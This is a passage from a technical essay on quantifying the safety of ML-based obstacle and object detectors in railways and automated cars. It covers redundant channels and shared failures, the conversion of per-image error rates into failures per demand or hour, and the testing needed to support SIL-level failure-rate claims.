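Gleirscher and colleagues read published results as showing that neither type of channel could yet get below a 2% miss rate, and they used 4% in their example. They also assumed that the train meets an obstacle, or conditions that degrade its images, twice a day. If the channels fail independently, the calculation is

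one module: 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016

three modules: 0.0016³ ≈ 4.1 × 10⁻⁹

dangerous misses per hour: (2/24) × 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰

This is about 300 times better than the target. A single module would miss an obstacle about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ times an hour, which is worse than SIL 1 allows. (Gleirscher and colleagues print 6 × 10⁻⁵ for a single module, but their own factors give the higher figure.)

Peleska and colleagues limit the result to trains travelling at up to 120 kilometres an hour, because they found no reliable failure probabilities for cameras at higher speeds. In a later report, they judge that nobody can yet give trustworthy assurance for driverless high-speed passenger trains. The calculation also leaves out false alarms. If each of the six channels independently raised a false alarm on 1% of clear scenes, together they would stop the train on about 6% of those scenes.

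Gleirscher and colleagues also modelled faults in the sensors and voters, but found that these faults hardly affected the result. Nearly all of the calculated safety comes from multiplying six miss rates, which is valid only if the channels miss obstacles independently.

Gleirscher and colleagues give separate arguments for independence in the hardware, the weather and the algorithms. The channels share no hardware. Fog or snow could blind all the cameras together, but at least one channel should recognise that its images are useless and stop the train. For the algorithms, they propose that engineers identify the pixels that determined each channel's answer and use a chi-squared test to check whether the two sets are related. If they are, the engineers would retrain or redesign the network. Gleirscher and colleagues describe this test but do not report carrying it out.

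The test may also measure the wrong thing. Two good detectors should both rely on the pixels that show the obstacle, so their pixel sets should be related. Even detectors that rely on different pixels could both miss a person in dark clothes at dusk.

The result holds only if the channels rarely miss the same obstacle. At two demands a day, the target allows about 1.2 obstacles in a million to be missed by all six channels. A single channel misses 40,000 in a million. If the other five channels also missed one in 33,000 of those obstacles, the train would only just meet the target.

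Railway rules do not allow the calculation either. EN 50129, a European standard for railway signalling, gives credit for redundancy only against random hardware faults. Gleirscher and colleagues regard a network's misses as systematic failures that still have a probability. They therefore use ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, which lets the failure model include such failures.

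### Mobileye's two world models

Mobileye makes a similar argument for cars. Many self-driving cars combine camera, radar and lidar data into one model of their surroundings. Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) describes a car with two complete models, one from cameras and one from radar and lidar. The company tested each in a separate fleet to show that a car could drive with either alone. Its chief executive, Amnon Shashua, compared the arrangement to carrying an iPhone and an Android phone and asking how likely both are to crash at once.

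According to Mobileye's *True Redundancy*, validating a system that merges its sensors early would take hundreds of millions of hours of data, while tens of thousands would be enough for each separate system. Weast, who worked at Intel when it was Mobileye's parent company, calculates that if each system has a dangerous sensing failure once in 10⁴ hours, both fail together once in 10⁸ hours, which is better than the target of once in 10⁷ hours. A fleet of 100 cars could demonstrate 10⁴ hours for one system within a few months.

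Multiplying two intervals in hours gives hours squared, so the calculation needs an assumption about how close together two failures must be to count as joint. It is correct if both must occur within the same hour, since the chance of that is 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸. If both must occur within the same minute, two independent systems with the same failure rates would fail together only about once in 6 × 10⁹ hours. Weast's figure is therefore cautious if sensing failures are brief and independent.

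If the two systems share 1% of their failures, they fail together about once in a million hours instead of once in 100 million. To meet the target of no more than one failure in 10 million hours, they can share no more than about one in 1,000 of their failures.

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Mobileye's 2017 paper, requires only that the probability of a joint failure be at most a constant, c, times the product of the separate probabilities, which is a weaker condition than strict independence. Without such a condition, the paper puts the necessary testing at more than 10⁹ hours. With Weast's figures, c can be no more than about 10.

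Mobileye has a better reason to expect independent failures than a designer who gives two networks the same camera image, because low sun can blind a camera without affecting radar. But Mobileye's two systems could still share a weakness, for instance if neither was trained on a certain rare vehicle. Mobileye does not report in either of its two public statements how often the systems failed together.

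### The arithmetic of shared failures

Suppose that two channels each miss one obstacle in 1,000, and that a fixed share of those misses has a common cause that defeats both. The remaining misses are independent. The probability that both miss is then

shared part: s × 0.001

independent part: ((1 − s) × 0.001)²

where s is the share.

| Share of misses in common | Both channels miss | Improvement on one channel |
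|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 1,000 times |
| 1% | 0.000011 | 91 times |
| 5% | 0.000051 | 20 times |
| 10% | 0.00010 | 10 times |
| 50% | 0.00050 | 2 times |

If two channels share 5% of their misses, the pair misses about 50 times as often as independence would predict, though still 20 times less often than a single channel. As the channels improve, coincidental independent misses soon become negligible, so adding a second channel cannot reduce the miss rate by much more than a factor of 1/s, where s is the fraction of misses they share.

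### Why hard inputs defeat different designs

Software engineers once hoped to make failures independent by having separate teams write the same program, a method called N-version programming. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published a test of this idea. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decided, from simulated radar data, whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson ran every version on the same million inputs. Most versions were very reliable and six never failed, but at least two failed together on 1,255 inputs, far more than would be expected if the versions failed independently.

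Programs written by AI also fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) reports a test of 48 versions written by AI coding agents, again on a million inputs. More than half never failed. On 429 inputs, at least two versions failed together, compared with about 115 expected under independence.

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had explained in 1985 why this should happen. Some inputs are harder than others, and they tend to be hard for everyone. Let θ(x) be the probability that a version picked at random from all those that teams might write fails on input x. Averaged over the operational profile,

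P(one version fails) = E[θ]

P(two versions fail together) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

Unless every input is equally hard, two versions fail together more often than independence predicts, even if the teams that built them never communicate.

For example, suppose that 2% of the obstacles on a railway are hard to see. Each of two detectors misses 5% of these and none of the others, so its overall miss rate is 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001. If the detectors fail independently on each hard obstacle, both miss 0.02 × 0.05² = 0.00005 of all obstacles. This is about the same as the 5% row in the table, although no single cause disables both detectors. A third detector of the same kind would reduce the rate to 0.0000025, compared with 0.000000001 if failures were independent across all obstacles.

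Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model in 1989 to versions that teams develop by different methods. Each method then has its own difficulty function, and the variance becomes a covariance:

P(both fail) = E[θ₁] · E[θ₂] + Cov(θ₁, θ₂)

If inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative, and the two methods fail together less often than independence predicts. This is the theoretical case for combining cameras with radar or lidar, as Mobileye and safe.trAIn do. The benefit depends on how the hard cases overlap. Low sun is hard only for the camera, but a small, distant object may be hard for every sensor.

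### How often neural networks share errors

Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, measured the overlap in errors directly. They drove a simulated car through a virtual town, recorded 2,000 images from each of five cameras, and ran several widely used detectors on them. They counted both missed objects and false detections as errors.

A single detector was wrong in about 19% of cases. With a second detector of a different design, both were wrong in about 10%. With five different detectors, all five were wrong in 4.4%, and no voting rule can correct an error that every detector makes. Using one detector with five cameras mounted side by side helped less, as it was wrong on the images from all five cameras in 9.7% of cases.

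The results for pairs show how much the design matters. Nagao and Machida give the share of cases in which both detectors were wrong and the share in which at least one was. From these we can calculate the pair's average error rate, and from that the highest share of cases in which both could be wrong if their errors were independent.

| Pair of detectors | Average error rate alone | Both wrong | Highest figure under independence |
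|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv5n (same family) | 20.3% | 15.6% | 4.1% |
| YOLOv8n and RT-DETR | 18.5% | 9.6% | 3.4% |
| FCOS and SSD | 19.6% | 7.1% | 3.9% |

The two YOLO models share about three-quarters of their errors. FCOS and SSD, which overlap least of the 21 pairs tested, still share more than a third. By the arithmetic above, a second channel that shares a third of the first one's misses improves the result at most about threefold. These were general-purpose detectors tested in a simulator, so detectors built for safety may share fewer or more errors.

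Networks with much lower error rates also share many of their errors. Doran and Reif (2020), in *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, tested pairs of networks on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. Two convolutional networks that differed in numerical precision were wrong on 0.42% and 0.49% of the images. Both gave the same wrong digit on 0.21% of the images, about 100 times the rate at which two independent networks would both be wrong. Pairing the better network with a simpler type hardly helped, because the simpler network repeated 45% of the better one's errors. Doran and Reif doubt that redundancy can be used for networks as it is for temperature sensors, which engineers understand well.

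The factor of 100 and the much smaller factors in the simulator are not directly comparable. If one detector is wrong 20% of the time, the rate at which two detectors are both wrong can be at most five times what independence predicts, because both cannot be wrong more often than either one alone. The share of errors the detectors have in common is a better guide to what a second channel contributes.

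*Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Sarna and Lin, 2025) examines the causes of shared errors. Li and colleagues work for the insurers Munich Re and Hartford Steam Boiler, which have an interest in whether many customers' models could fail at once. On house-price data, every pair of models had positively correlated errors. On small photographs, two convolutional networks had errors that correlated strongly with each other but only weakly with those of other kinds of model. Errors were more widely correlated among language models fine-tuned on financial news, which Li and colleagues attribute to the models' similar architecture. They did not try to make the models accurate, so the pattern is more informative than the exact values. It suggests that two suppliers who start from the same public data or the same pre-trained model may deliver less diversity than the buyer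 expects.

Redundant networks can still be useful when they disagree. At the Safety Critical Systems Club seminar in Munich, Carsten Thomas and Philipp Jaß of HTW Berlin presented a system in which three different networks mark the railway track in an image. A majority vote on each pixel improved accuracy, and the networks' combined confidence made errors easier to detect. A train can slow down when its networks disagree, but this safeguard doesn't work if they all make the same mistake.

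### What would justify credit for a second channel

TR 5469 lists ways to make redundant AI components more diverse, such as using different development teams, labelling rules, training data, problem formulations, sensors and hardware. These measures are reasons to expect fewer shared failures, but they do not show how many remain. TR 5469 also suggests using verification and simulation to argue that the redundant networks have no common-cause failures. However, a simulation can reveal only the shared failures it reproduces, so if it renders wet clothing unrealistically, it could miss a shared failure that real wet clothing would cause.

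The most direct evidence is the number of the first channel's misses that the second channel catches. If it catches 59 out of 59, the designer can claim with 95% confidence that it fails to detect fewer than 5% of the obstacles the first channel misses, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. The misses must be representative of those in service, and each must come from a separate encounter, since successive images of one obstacle are nearly the same.

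This count saves no testing. A channel with a miss rate of 0.001 has to meet about 59,000 obstacles to produce 59 misses, and testing the pair directly against a joint miss rate of 0.00005 would take about 60,000. Mobileye's large saving therefore comes from accepting independence on other grounds, such as the physics of the sensors. If the company had to demonstrate by driving that the two systems share no more than one failure in 1,000, most of the saving would disappear.

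A compromise based on the Eckhardt and Lee model is to sort obstacles by what makes them hard, such as distance, darkness or rain, and measure each channel's miss rate separately in each group. Engineers then multiply the two rates within each group and average the products, weighted by how often each group occurs. In the railway example, measuring a 5% miss rate on hard obstacles would take hundreds or a few thousand encounters instead of tens of thousands. The method assumes independence only within a group, but the result will be too low if the engineers overlook something that makes obstacles hard for both channels.

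The amount of this evidence a designer needs depends on the target. Two detectors that each miss 5% of obstacles can meet a budget of 0.01, such as safe.trAIn's, if the second catches at least 80% of what the first misses. Testing could demonstrate this if the second detector caught 14 out of 14 misses, which would take about 280 obstacle encounters. The freight train's target requires the other five channels to catch all but one in 33,000 of the first channel's misses. Demonstrating that by counting would take about 100,000 misses, or about 2.5 million obstacle encounters.

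## Converting errors per image into failures per hour or per demand

The calculations for redundant detectors start from the chance of missing an obstacle, but developers usually measure the share of labelled objects that a network misses in single images. They cannot enter this score directly in a failure budget, which counts dangerous failures per demand or per hour. For example, the flame detector's miss rate of 0.003 is per image, but a fire that burns for a minute in front of a camera taking ten images a second appears in 600 images.

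Benchmarks also define errors in ways that have little to do with danger. Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) point out in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* that KITTI, a public collection of recordings from German roads, counts a car as detected only if the network's box overlaps the true one by at least 70%. In their simulations of a jaywalking pedestrian, random errors in the pedestrian's measured position made little difference to safety. In a variant, the simulated perception system detected the pedestrian in every image, giving it perfect recall, but sometimes mistook the pedestrian for a new object. As the chance of this mistake approached one half, the car could no longer estimate the pedestrian's speed and did not brake.

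### The chain of conversion

The rate of harmful failures per hour, F, is the product of three factors:

F = D × M × C

- D is the number of times per hour that a situation arises in which the function is needed, such as a person standing in the vehicle's path.
- M is the probability that the component misses the hazard throughout the time available for reacting to it.
- C is the probability that such a miss leads to harm.

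Suppose someone steps in front of a driverless factory truck once every 100 hours, the detector completely misses one in 1,000 of these people, and half of those missed get out of the way. Then F is 0.01 × 0.001 × 0.5, or 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is in the SIL 1 band. If several kinds of situation can arise, the designer calculates F for each and adds the results.

For a low-demand function, the analysts have already used D to set the budget, so the designer compares M × C with the PFD. In either case, if the analysts allowed for people getting out of the way when they chose the SIL, the designer must not count that again in C, which then covers only what the rest of the safety function does to catch the error. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* proposes connecting a system's target to its ML component through a systematic hazard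 study followed by a fault tree.

The benchmark score influences M but does not appear in the formula. M also depends on how many images the component receives and whether its errors come one at a time or in runs.

### Five images of one obstacle

The same benchmark score can be compatible with every level in the table, depending on how strongly misses are correlated between images. Suppose a network misses an obstacle in one image out of ten and processes five images before it is too late to brake. The function fails only if the network misses the obstacle in all five. If the misses are independent, M is 0.1⁵, or 0.00001, which is the best value in the SIL 4 band. If whatever hides the obstacle in one image hides it in all five, M is 0.1, just outside SIL 1.

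Intermediate cases depend on r, the chance that the network misses the obstacle in an image after missing it in the previous one. If this chance does not depend on results from earlier images, M = 0.1 × r⁴.

| r | M, the chance of missing all five | Level for a low-demand function |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent) | 0.00001 | SIL 4 |
| 20% | 0.00016 | SIL 3 |
| 50% | 0.006 | SIL 2 |
| 90% | 0.07 | SIL 1 |
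| 100% | 0.1 | none |

Images taken closer together are more alike, so r rises with the frame rate. If images were independent, ten images in the same time would give an M of 10⁻¹⁰, and a designer could reach any target by buying a faster camera.

Whether errors persist from one image to the next depends on their cause. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by EASA and the aviation software company Daedalean, distinguishes isolated quirks from weak regions. Changing a single pixel may correct a quirk, so an error on one image does not make an error on the next more likely. In a weak region, where training data were thin or the task is harder, the network will probably get the next image wrong too. The report calls for developers to check average errors in separate parts of the operating conditions, because a good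 overall average can hide a weak region.

Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, describe a KITTI recording in which a detector loses a car for three frames, probably because the car is far away and its black surfaces absorb the laser light. If tracking software is designed to treat misses as independent, with a rate of 5%, three in a row reduce the estimated probability that the car exists from 99.9% to 11%. If it is designed to treat misses as tending to persist, the estimate is still 87.5%. A false assumption of independence can therefore cause a tracker to drop real cars, as well as making the safety calculation wrong.

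Piazzoni and colleagues also simulated a car that follows another vehicle up to a red light but detects it only intermittently. Raising the detection rate above about 75% did not reduce collisions further. The length of the gaps in detection mattered much more. Engineers can avoid guessing r by measuring M directly over whole encounters, as safe.trAIn intended to do with its recall on obstacle scenarios.

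### A stopped car ahead

Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, work through the full conversion for an automated car approaching a stopped car in a small city. A lidar detector produces ten frames a second. Tracking software stops tracking a car it has already seen only after nine missed frames in a row. They calculate from braking physics and simulation that, in the worst case, another five missed frames make a collision unavoidable. A collision therefore takes at least 14 missed frames, and the approach lasts at most 55 frames.

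On KITTI frames with a car ahead, the detector missed that car 5.2% of the time in ordinary scenes. Allowing for sampling error raises this to 6.7%, which makes the chance of 14 or more misses about 0.00001 if frames are independent. At 5.2%, the chance would be about a nineteenth as large. There were only 67 frames of crowded scenes, so allowing for sampling error in the same way raises the measured miss rate from 4.5% to 11%, and the chance of 14 or more misses is then 0.002. Weighting these chances by how common each kind of scene is gives an M of about 0.0001, nearly nine-tenths of which comes from the crowded scenes.

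They then assume a stopped car at every junction, a junction every 500 metres, and a crash after every such miss. This gives an upper limit of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ on the probability of a crash per frame. An hour contains 36,000 frames, so the limit per hour is about 0.008, or one crash in 125 hours of driving at 40 kilometres an hour. The per-frame figure would be in the SIL 2 range only if it were misread as a rate per hour.

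Unlike the assumptions about junctions and crashes, the assumption that frames are independent is not cautious. Salay and colleagues consider independence reasonable for errors caused by rain or snow. But a car with a poorly reflecting surface stays hard to see, and they accept that a detector that misses an unusual car once will probably miss it in every later frame. If one stopped car in 10,000 were like that, M would double.

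### From a safety target to a required recall

Pai's 2025 paper works in the opposite direction, from an aviation safety target down to a network. Its example is a braking and warning system that looks for No Entry signs while an aircraft taxis, to alert the crew before they enter a restricted area. Pilots are supposed to see the signs themselves, and the alert is a backup in case they are distracted. The safety assessment therefore rates a malfunction of the system as "minor", the class for a slight loss of safety margin.

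| Step | Figure |
|---|---|
| Permitted rate for a minor malfunction | 10⁻³ per flight hour |
| Share allotted to signs that the ML component misses | 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight |
| The same, halved because an average flight meets two signs | 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation |
| Highest miss probability per image that meets this target | 0.124 |
| Requirement on the network, with a margin | miss probability at most 0.1, so recall at least 0.9 |

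An average flight lasts four hours, so the value in the second row is a tenth of what the first would permit over a flight. Pai treats the network's generalisation error as a probability of failure and puts its misses in the fault tree next to the hardware failures. Pai acknowledges that this departs from recommended practice.

Pai converts failures per sign into errors per image using the logic that confirms a detection. The component reports a sign if the network finds it in at least six of 12 successive images. The number 12 comes from an earlier assessment of the same system by Konstantin Dmitriev and others. At 30 knots, a pilot who takes three seconds to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs about 66 metres to stop. If the network has to find the sign from 85 metres away, this leaves about 1.2 seconds to confirm the detection, enough for 12 images at ten a second.

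The component misses the sign if seven or more images fail. Pai treats the images as independent trials with a constant miss probability p, so that

P(sign missed) = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. The result equals the target of 0.0002 when p is about 0.124. At the required 0.1 it is 0.00005, a quarter of what the target permits. The vote among images is what allows a network with a recall of only 90% to support a detection rate of 99.98%.

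Dmitriev and others had used the Poisson distribution instead, and allowed a miss probability of 0.19 while requiring at least five detections out of 12. Pai calls the justification for those choices weak. By the formula above, a system with those values would miss about one sign in 2,500, twice the permitted rate.

Pai also calculates how many test samples the network needs. The tolerance is 0.012, half the gap between 0.124 and 0.1, and the chance of exceeding it may be at most one in 1,000. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound, then gives 26,393 independent samples.

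Pai acknowledges that the network is deterministic and systematic, so it does not behave as the formula assumes. Successive images from a taxiing aircraft are correlated, so the independence condition "is not met". The miss probability is constant only while the input distribution stays the same.

Pai replies that random behaviour lies between a network that is always right and one that is always wrong, and that the requirements meet the target by construction. But the misses could all fall on the same signs, as in Hawkins's road-sign example. A network that misses one sign in ten in all 12 images can have the required recall of 0.9 and still miss 500 times as many signs as the target allows. Pai's better safeguard is to use the formula only for setting requirements. Engineers must verify the component on realistic, correlated sequences, against the limits for both whole signs and images.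 The network in this example would fail that test. A recall of 0.9 is therefore a useful design goal, but reaching it is no evidence that the component meets the safety target.

### Near and distant misses

A benchmark usually gives every missed object the same weight. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 pedestrians close to the car and 9,000 far away. One detector misses 100 of the distant ones and none of the near ones, while another misses 50 of each. Both have a recall of 99%, but the second misses one nearby pedestrian in 20. A distant pedestrian will appear in many more images before the car arrives, but a near one may not.

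The distance at which a missed object becomes dangerous depends on the car's speed. With a reaction time of half a second and braking at 8 metres per second squared, a car needs about 13 metres to stop from 40 kilometres an hour and about 100 metres from 130. An object missed at 60 metres is no immediate danger in town but may be fatal on a motorway. In *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, Czarnecki and Salay (2019) therefore ask for a detection range, a limit on uncertainty and a time limit that vary with the driving scenario.

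Engineers can count only the errors that could be hazardous. For the stopped car, Salay and colleagues counted only misses of the vehicle directly ahead. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) reuses their case and treats a miss as hazardous only inside a marked region of the image. In *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022), a paper on the mean time between failures of automated vehicles, Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues count an error in the measured gap to the car ahead only if it makes the gap appear longer than the required safe distance when it is shorter.

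Errors that do count can still differ in the harm they cause. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) describes a measure called "incurred severity", which compares the worst outcome of the actions the car would choose based on what it perceived with the worst outcome it would risk if it perceived the scene correctly. According to the review, a valid risk figure also needs the real-world frequency of each scene. A designer could then multiply each rate of harm by a severity weight and add up the products, but someone would have to decide how many minor injuries equal one death. Salay and colleagues suggest a separate calculation for each severity level. The definition of a dangerous miss can change between levels, since a faster oncoming car may leave time for fewer missed frames before a crash.

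### False alarms as a hazard

Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger (2020), in *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems*, give unnecessary braking as an example of a failure of the whole automated vehicle. False alarms therefore need their own conversion, which joins the two steps already described for emergency braking, from false detections to braking and from braking to harm:

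F = A × L × C

A is the number of separate false detections per hour, L is the chance that one lasts long enough to make the vehicle brake, and C is the chance that the braking causes harm. This formula has no demand rate, because a false alarm can occur whenever the detector is running. A train's obstacle detector may therefore need an hourly limit on unjustified braking even if it has a PFD for missed obstacles.

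Oboril and colleagues estimate C for a motorway. At 130 kilometres an hour, a false alarm that makes a car brake hard for one second can cause a severe collision only if the vehicle behind follows at less than 20 metres. They conclude that false alarms matter much less than misses in this setting and leave false alarms out of their results. This conclusion depends on most false alarms being brief, and some are not. In one KITTI recording, a bicycle, a signpost and some barrier poles together looked like a vehicle for several frames, though the detector's confidence was only about 15% each time. Motro and Ghosh give an illustrative calculation in which a tracker that treats four such detections as independent evidence assigns a 99.8% probability to a vehicle being there.

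Measures against false alarms tend to increase misses. If Pai's component needed seven detections out of 12 instead of six, a false confirmation would be less likely, but the highest tolerable miss probability per image would fall from 0.124 to about 0.08. Requiring only five would raise that limit to about 0.17. Pai's derivation covers only missed signs, and the paper acknowledges that this makes the requirements too optimistic.

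### Demand or continuous mode

A detector that processes images all day can still belong to a low-demand function, because each hazard counts as a demand, not each image. This is why safe.trAIn could use a probability of dangerous failure on demand (PFD) for a system that monitors the track continuously. A detector in a city car encounters potential hazards many times an hour, so IEC 61508 would require a frequency of dangerous failure per hour (PFH).

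A designer who uses the wrong scale can be wrong by a large factor. A detector that misses one stopped car in 1,000 would qualify for SIL 2 on the PFD scale. At 80 stopped cars an hour, the rate Salay and colleagues assume, it would fail 0.08 times an hour, which is 8,000 times the limit for SIL 1. If every miss caused a crash, the detector could miss no more than one stopped car in eight million to reach SIL 1.

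Some situations last too long to count as single demands. Salay and colleagues contrast stopping for a stationary car, which analysts can count, with following another vehicle at a steady pace, where exposure is a share of driving time. ISO 26262 allows both measures. For the steady case the formula changes to

F = E × S × C

where E is the number of errors per hour that are serious enough to matter and S is the share of time in which such an error would be dangerous.

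Oboril and colleagues use this form for motorway driving and treat every serious miss in a dangerous situation as a collision, so C is 1. They estimated S at 19.9% from drone recordings of German motorways, mostly because of cars closing on slower ones ahead. Human drivers there have a severe accident about once in 130,000 hours. For an automated car to have one only once in a million hours, its perception system could make at most 5 × 10⁻⁶ serious misses per hour, or one in 200,000 hours.

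Oboril and colleagues then tried the method on an academic lidar detector with a recall of about 90%. In 1.4 hours of recordings, it made three serious misses lasting 17 frames in total. They counted each frame as a separate miss, which gives 12.1 misses an hour and a severe collision about every 0.4 hours. (The paper prints 12.1 per second, but its figures give 12.1 per hour.) They acknowledge that this count treats one miss lasting 500 frames the same as 100 misses lasting five frames each. If they had counted the three misses as three events, the interval between severe collisions would have been about 2.3 hours. They meant the example only as an illustration, and it assumes the worst case, in which every missed vehicle is standing still.

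Multiplying E by S also assumes that errors are no more common in dangerous situations than in safe ones. Heavy spray on a motorway could both hide the car ahead and make its driver brake, in which case the product would be too low. Engineers can reduce this underestimate by measuring E separately in the situations that make up S, but they need enough recordings of each.

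## How much testing a claimed failure rate needs

Once engineers have defined a demand and a dangerous miss, they need evidence that misses are as rare as the budget requires. In the simplest test, they present the system with a number of separate demands and accept it only if it handles every one.

### The failure-free test

Suppose that the true PFD is p and that the demands are independent. The chance that the system gets through n of them without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, a system exactly at the limit should pass by luck no more than 5% of the time. Setting the chance equal to 1 − confidence and solving for n gives

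n = ln(1 − confidence) / ln(1 − p)

For small p at 95% confidence, n is close to 3/p. For a function that runs continuously, the required test time is T = −ln(1 − confidence)/λ, where λ is the claimed PFH. This is the distance formula for emergency braking with hours in place of kilometres.

| SIL | Highest PFD | Demands without failure | Highest PFH | Hours without failure | Years for one unit |
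|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 29 | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 299 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 340 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 2,995 | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 29,956 | 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 34,000 |

Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, give rounded versions of these figures. Their figures for 99% confidence are about 50% higher. They also point out that under IEC 61508 a program inherits a reliability target from its safety function, but the standard, oddly, does not require anyone to demonstrate that the program meets it. They knew of very few cases in which anyone had done so adequately.

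A system is likely to pass only if it is much better than the claim. A detector with a PFD of 0.005, half the limit of 0.01, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 demands without a failure. For a 90% chance, its PFD would have to be about 0.00035, roughly 1/28 of the limit.

### What one failure does to the count

As with unintended braking, a test plan can allow some failures if the team fixes the number in advance, but each allowed failure makes the test longer.

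| Failures allowed | Demands for a PFD of 0.01 | Hours for a PFH of 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 300 million |
| 1 | 473 | 474 million |
| 2 | 628 | 630 million |
| 3 | 773 | 775 million |

The hours come from the chi-squared distribution, as Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use*, a chipmaker's engineering blog, explains:

T = χ²/(2λ)

Here χ² is the quantile for the chosen confidence with 2f + 2 degrees of freedom, and f is the number of failures. ISO 26262 uses the same formula with only 70% confidence, which cuts the failure-free time needed for a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour from 30 million hours to 12 million.

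Analog Devices reports the view that any systematic failure is unacceptable, so the team should fix the cause and restart the count from zero. Even under a plan that allows failures, the count has to restart after a fix, because a component with a corrected bug usually counts as a different component, according to *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*. An ML team that retrains its network every few months would have to keep restarting its count.

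For a network with known errors, the team has to use an upper confidence bound on the error rate. The flame detector that missed 30 of 10,000 test images has a measured miss rate of 0.003, but its upper bound at 95% confidence is about 0.0041. The detector could have missed no more than 20 of those images to support the 0.003 entered for the sensor in the fault tree. If a demand is a whole fire rather than a single image, supporting the same entry requires testing on 998 separate fires without a miss.

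### Which end of the SIL band

Braband and Schäbe considered whether a long record of use could replace an analysis of the model. They estimated that the record would need at least 3 million failure-free hours for SIL 1 and 300 million for SIL 4, and judged such totals hard to accumulate in practice.

The figures of 3 million hours for SIL 1 and 300 million hours for SIL 4 come from different ends of their bands. At 95% confidence, 3 million hours supports a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, the strict end of SIL 1, while 300 million hours supports 10⁻⁸, the lenient end of SIL 4. The figures therefore differ by a factor of 100. If they came from the same end of each band, they would differ by a factor of 1,000, because SIL 1 and SIL 4 are three levels apart.

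| SIL | Hours for the lenient end | Hours for the strict end | Braband and Schäbe (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300,000 | 3 million | 3 million |
| 2 | 3 million | 30 million | |
| 3 | 30 million | 300 million | |
| 4 | 300 million | 3 billion | 300 million |

In 2015, *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*, by the same two engineers, used the lenient end of the failure-rate range for SIL 1, which gives 300,000 hours. According to Analog Devices, the table in IEC 61508-7 uses the strict end, which gives 30 million hours for SIL 2. One possible reason is that the component is only part of a safety function and should use only a tenth of the function's failure budget. At the strict end, SIL 4 would require 3 billion hours.

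The railway standard EN 50129 recommends much less. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* quotes its recommendation for SIL 3 and SIL 4, which is one million hours of operation over at least two years, along with a safety analysis and records of every change. By the formula, a million failure-free hours supports a failure rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, in the SIL 1 band.

### Hours that do not count

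The formula is valid only under strict conditions. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a client who wants to run SIL 3 software on an existing operating system and has logs of about 100 million failure-free hours, over three times what the table requires. They would not accept the claim as it stands. The operating system retains information over time, so everything it receives between start-up and shut-down forms a single long input, which will probably never recur. The logged hours are evidence about future use only if future inputs follow the same distribution as the logged ones, and Ladkin and Littlewood see no practical way to show that.

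Another condition is that someone notices and records every failure. An ML system's failures often leave no trace. If a driverless truck fails to detect a person who then steps out of the way, the log shows an uneventful trip. In a redundant design, a second detector may catch the object, so nobody investigates the first one's miss. A fleet's "failure-free" hours therefore include an unknown number of misses, unless engineers check the recordings with a better detector or by eye.

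Hidden dependencies can also undermine a good record. In one assessment that Ladkin and Littlewood recount, the developers were sure that their software did not use GPS. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly. No amount of operation with a clear GPS signal would have revealed the dependency.

### The limits set out in 1993

Ladkin and Littlewood trace the case against demonstrating very low failure rates by testing to two papers from 1993. One of them, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA, considers flight software, which has the strictest targets. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) puts aviation's top level at 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. A failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight is stricter still, at one failure in 10¹⁰ hours. At that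 rate, a single test computer would run for more than a million years on average before it failed, and 10,000 computers running in parallel would take about 114 years to produce one failure.

Butler and Finelli also examined two possible ways to avoid this much testing. Reliability growth models extrapolate from the lengthening gaps between failures as programmers remove bugs, but they too need excessive testing to demonstrate such low failure rates. N-version programming would help if the versions failed independently, but confirming this at such low rates would take as long as testing the whole system.

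Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached the same limit from a Bayesian starting point. Suppose that an observer has no prior view about the failure rate, so that every value seems equally plausible, and the software then runs for T hours without failing. The chance that it will run for another t hours is

T/(T + t)

An observer with little prior evidence about a system, after seeing it run for 1,000 hours without failure, should give it an even chance of surviving the next 1,000 hours and about a 1 in 11 chance of surviving the next 10,000. Anyone who is confident after that test that the system will survive a billion hours must have been nearly as confident before it. Their confidence comes from other evidence, such as the development process or the simplicity of the design. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that such evidence could support such strong confidence.

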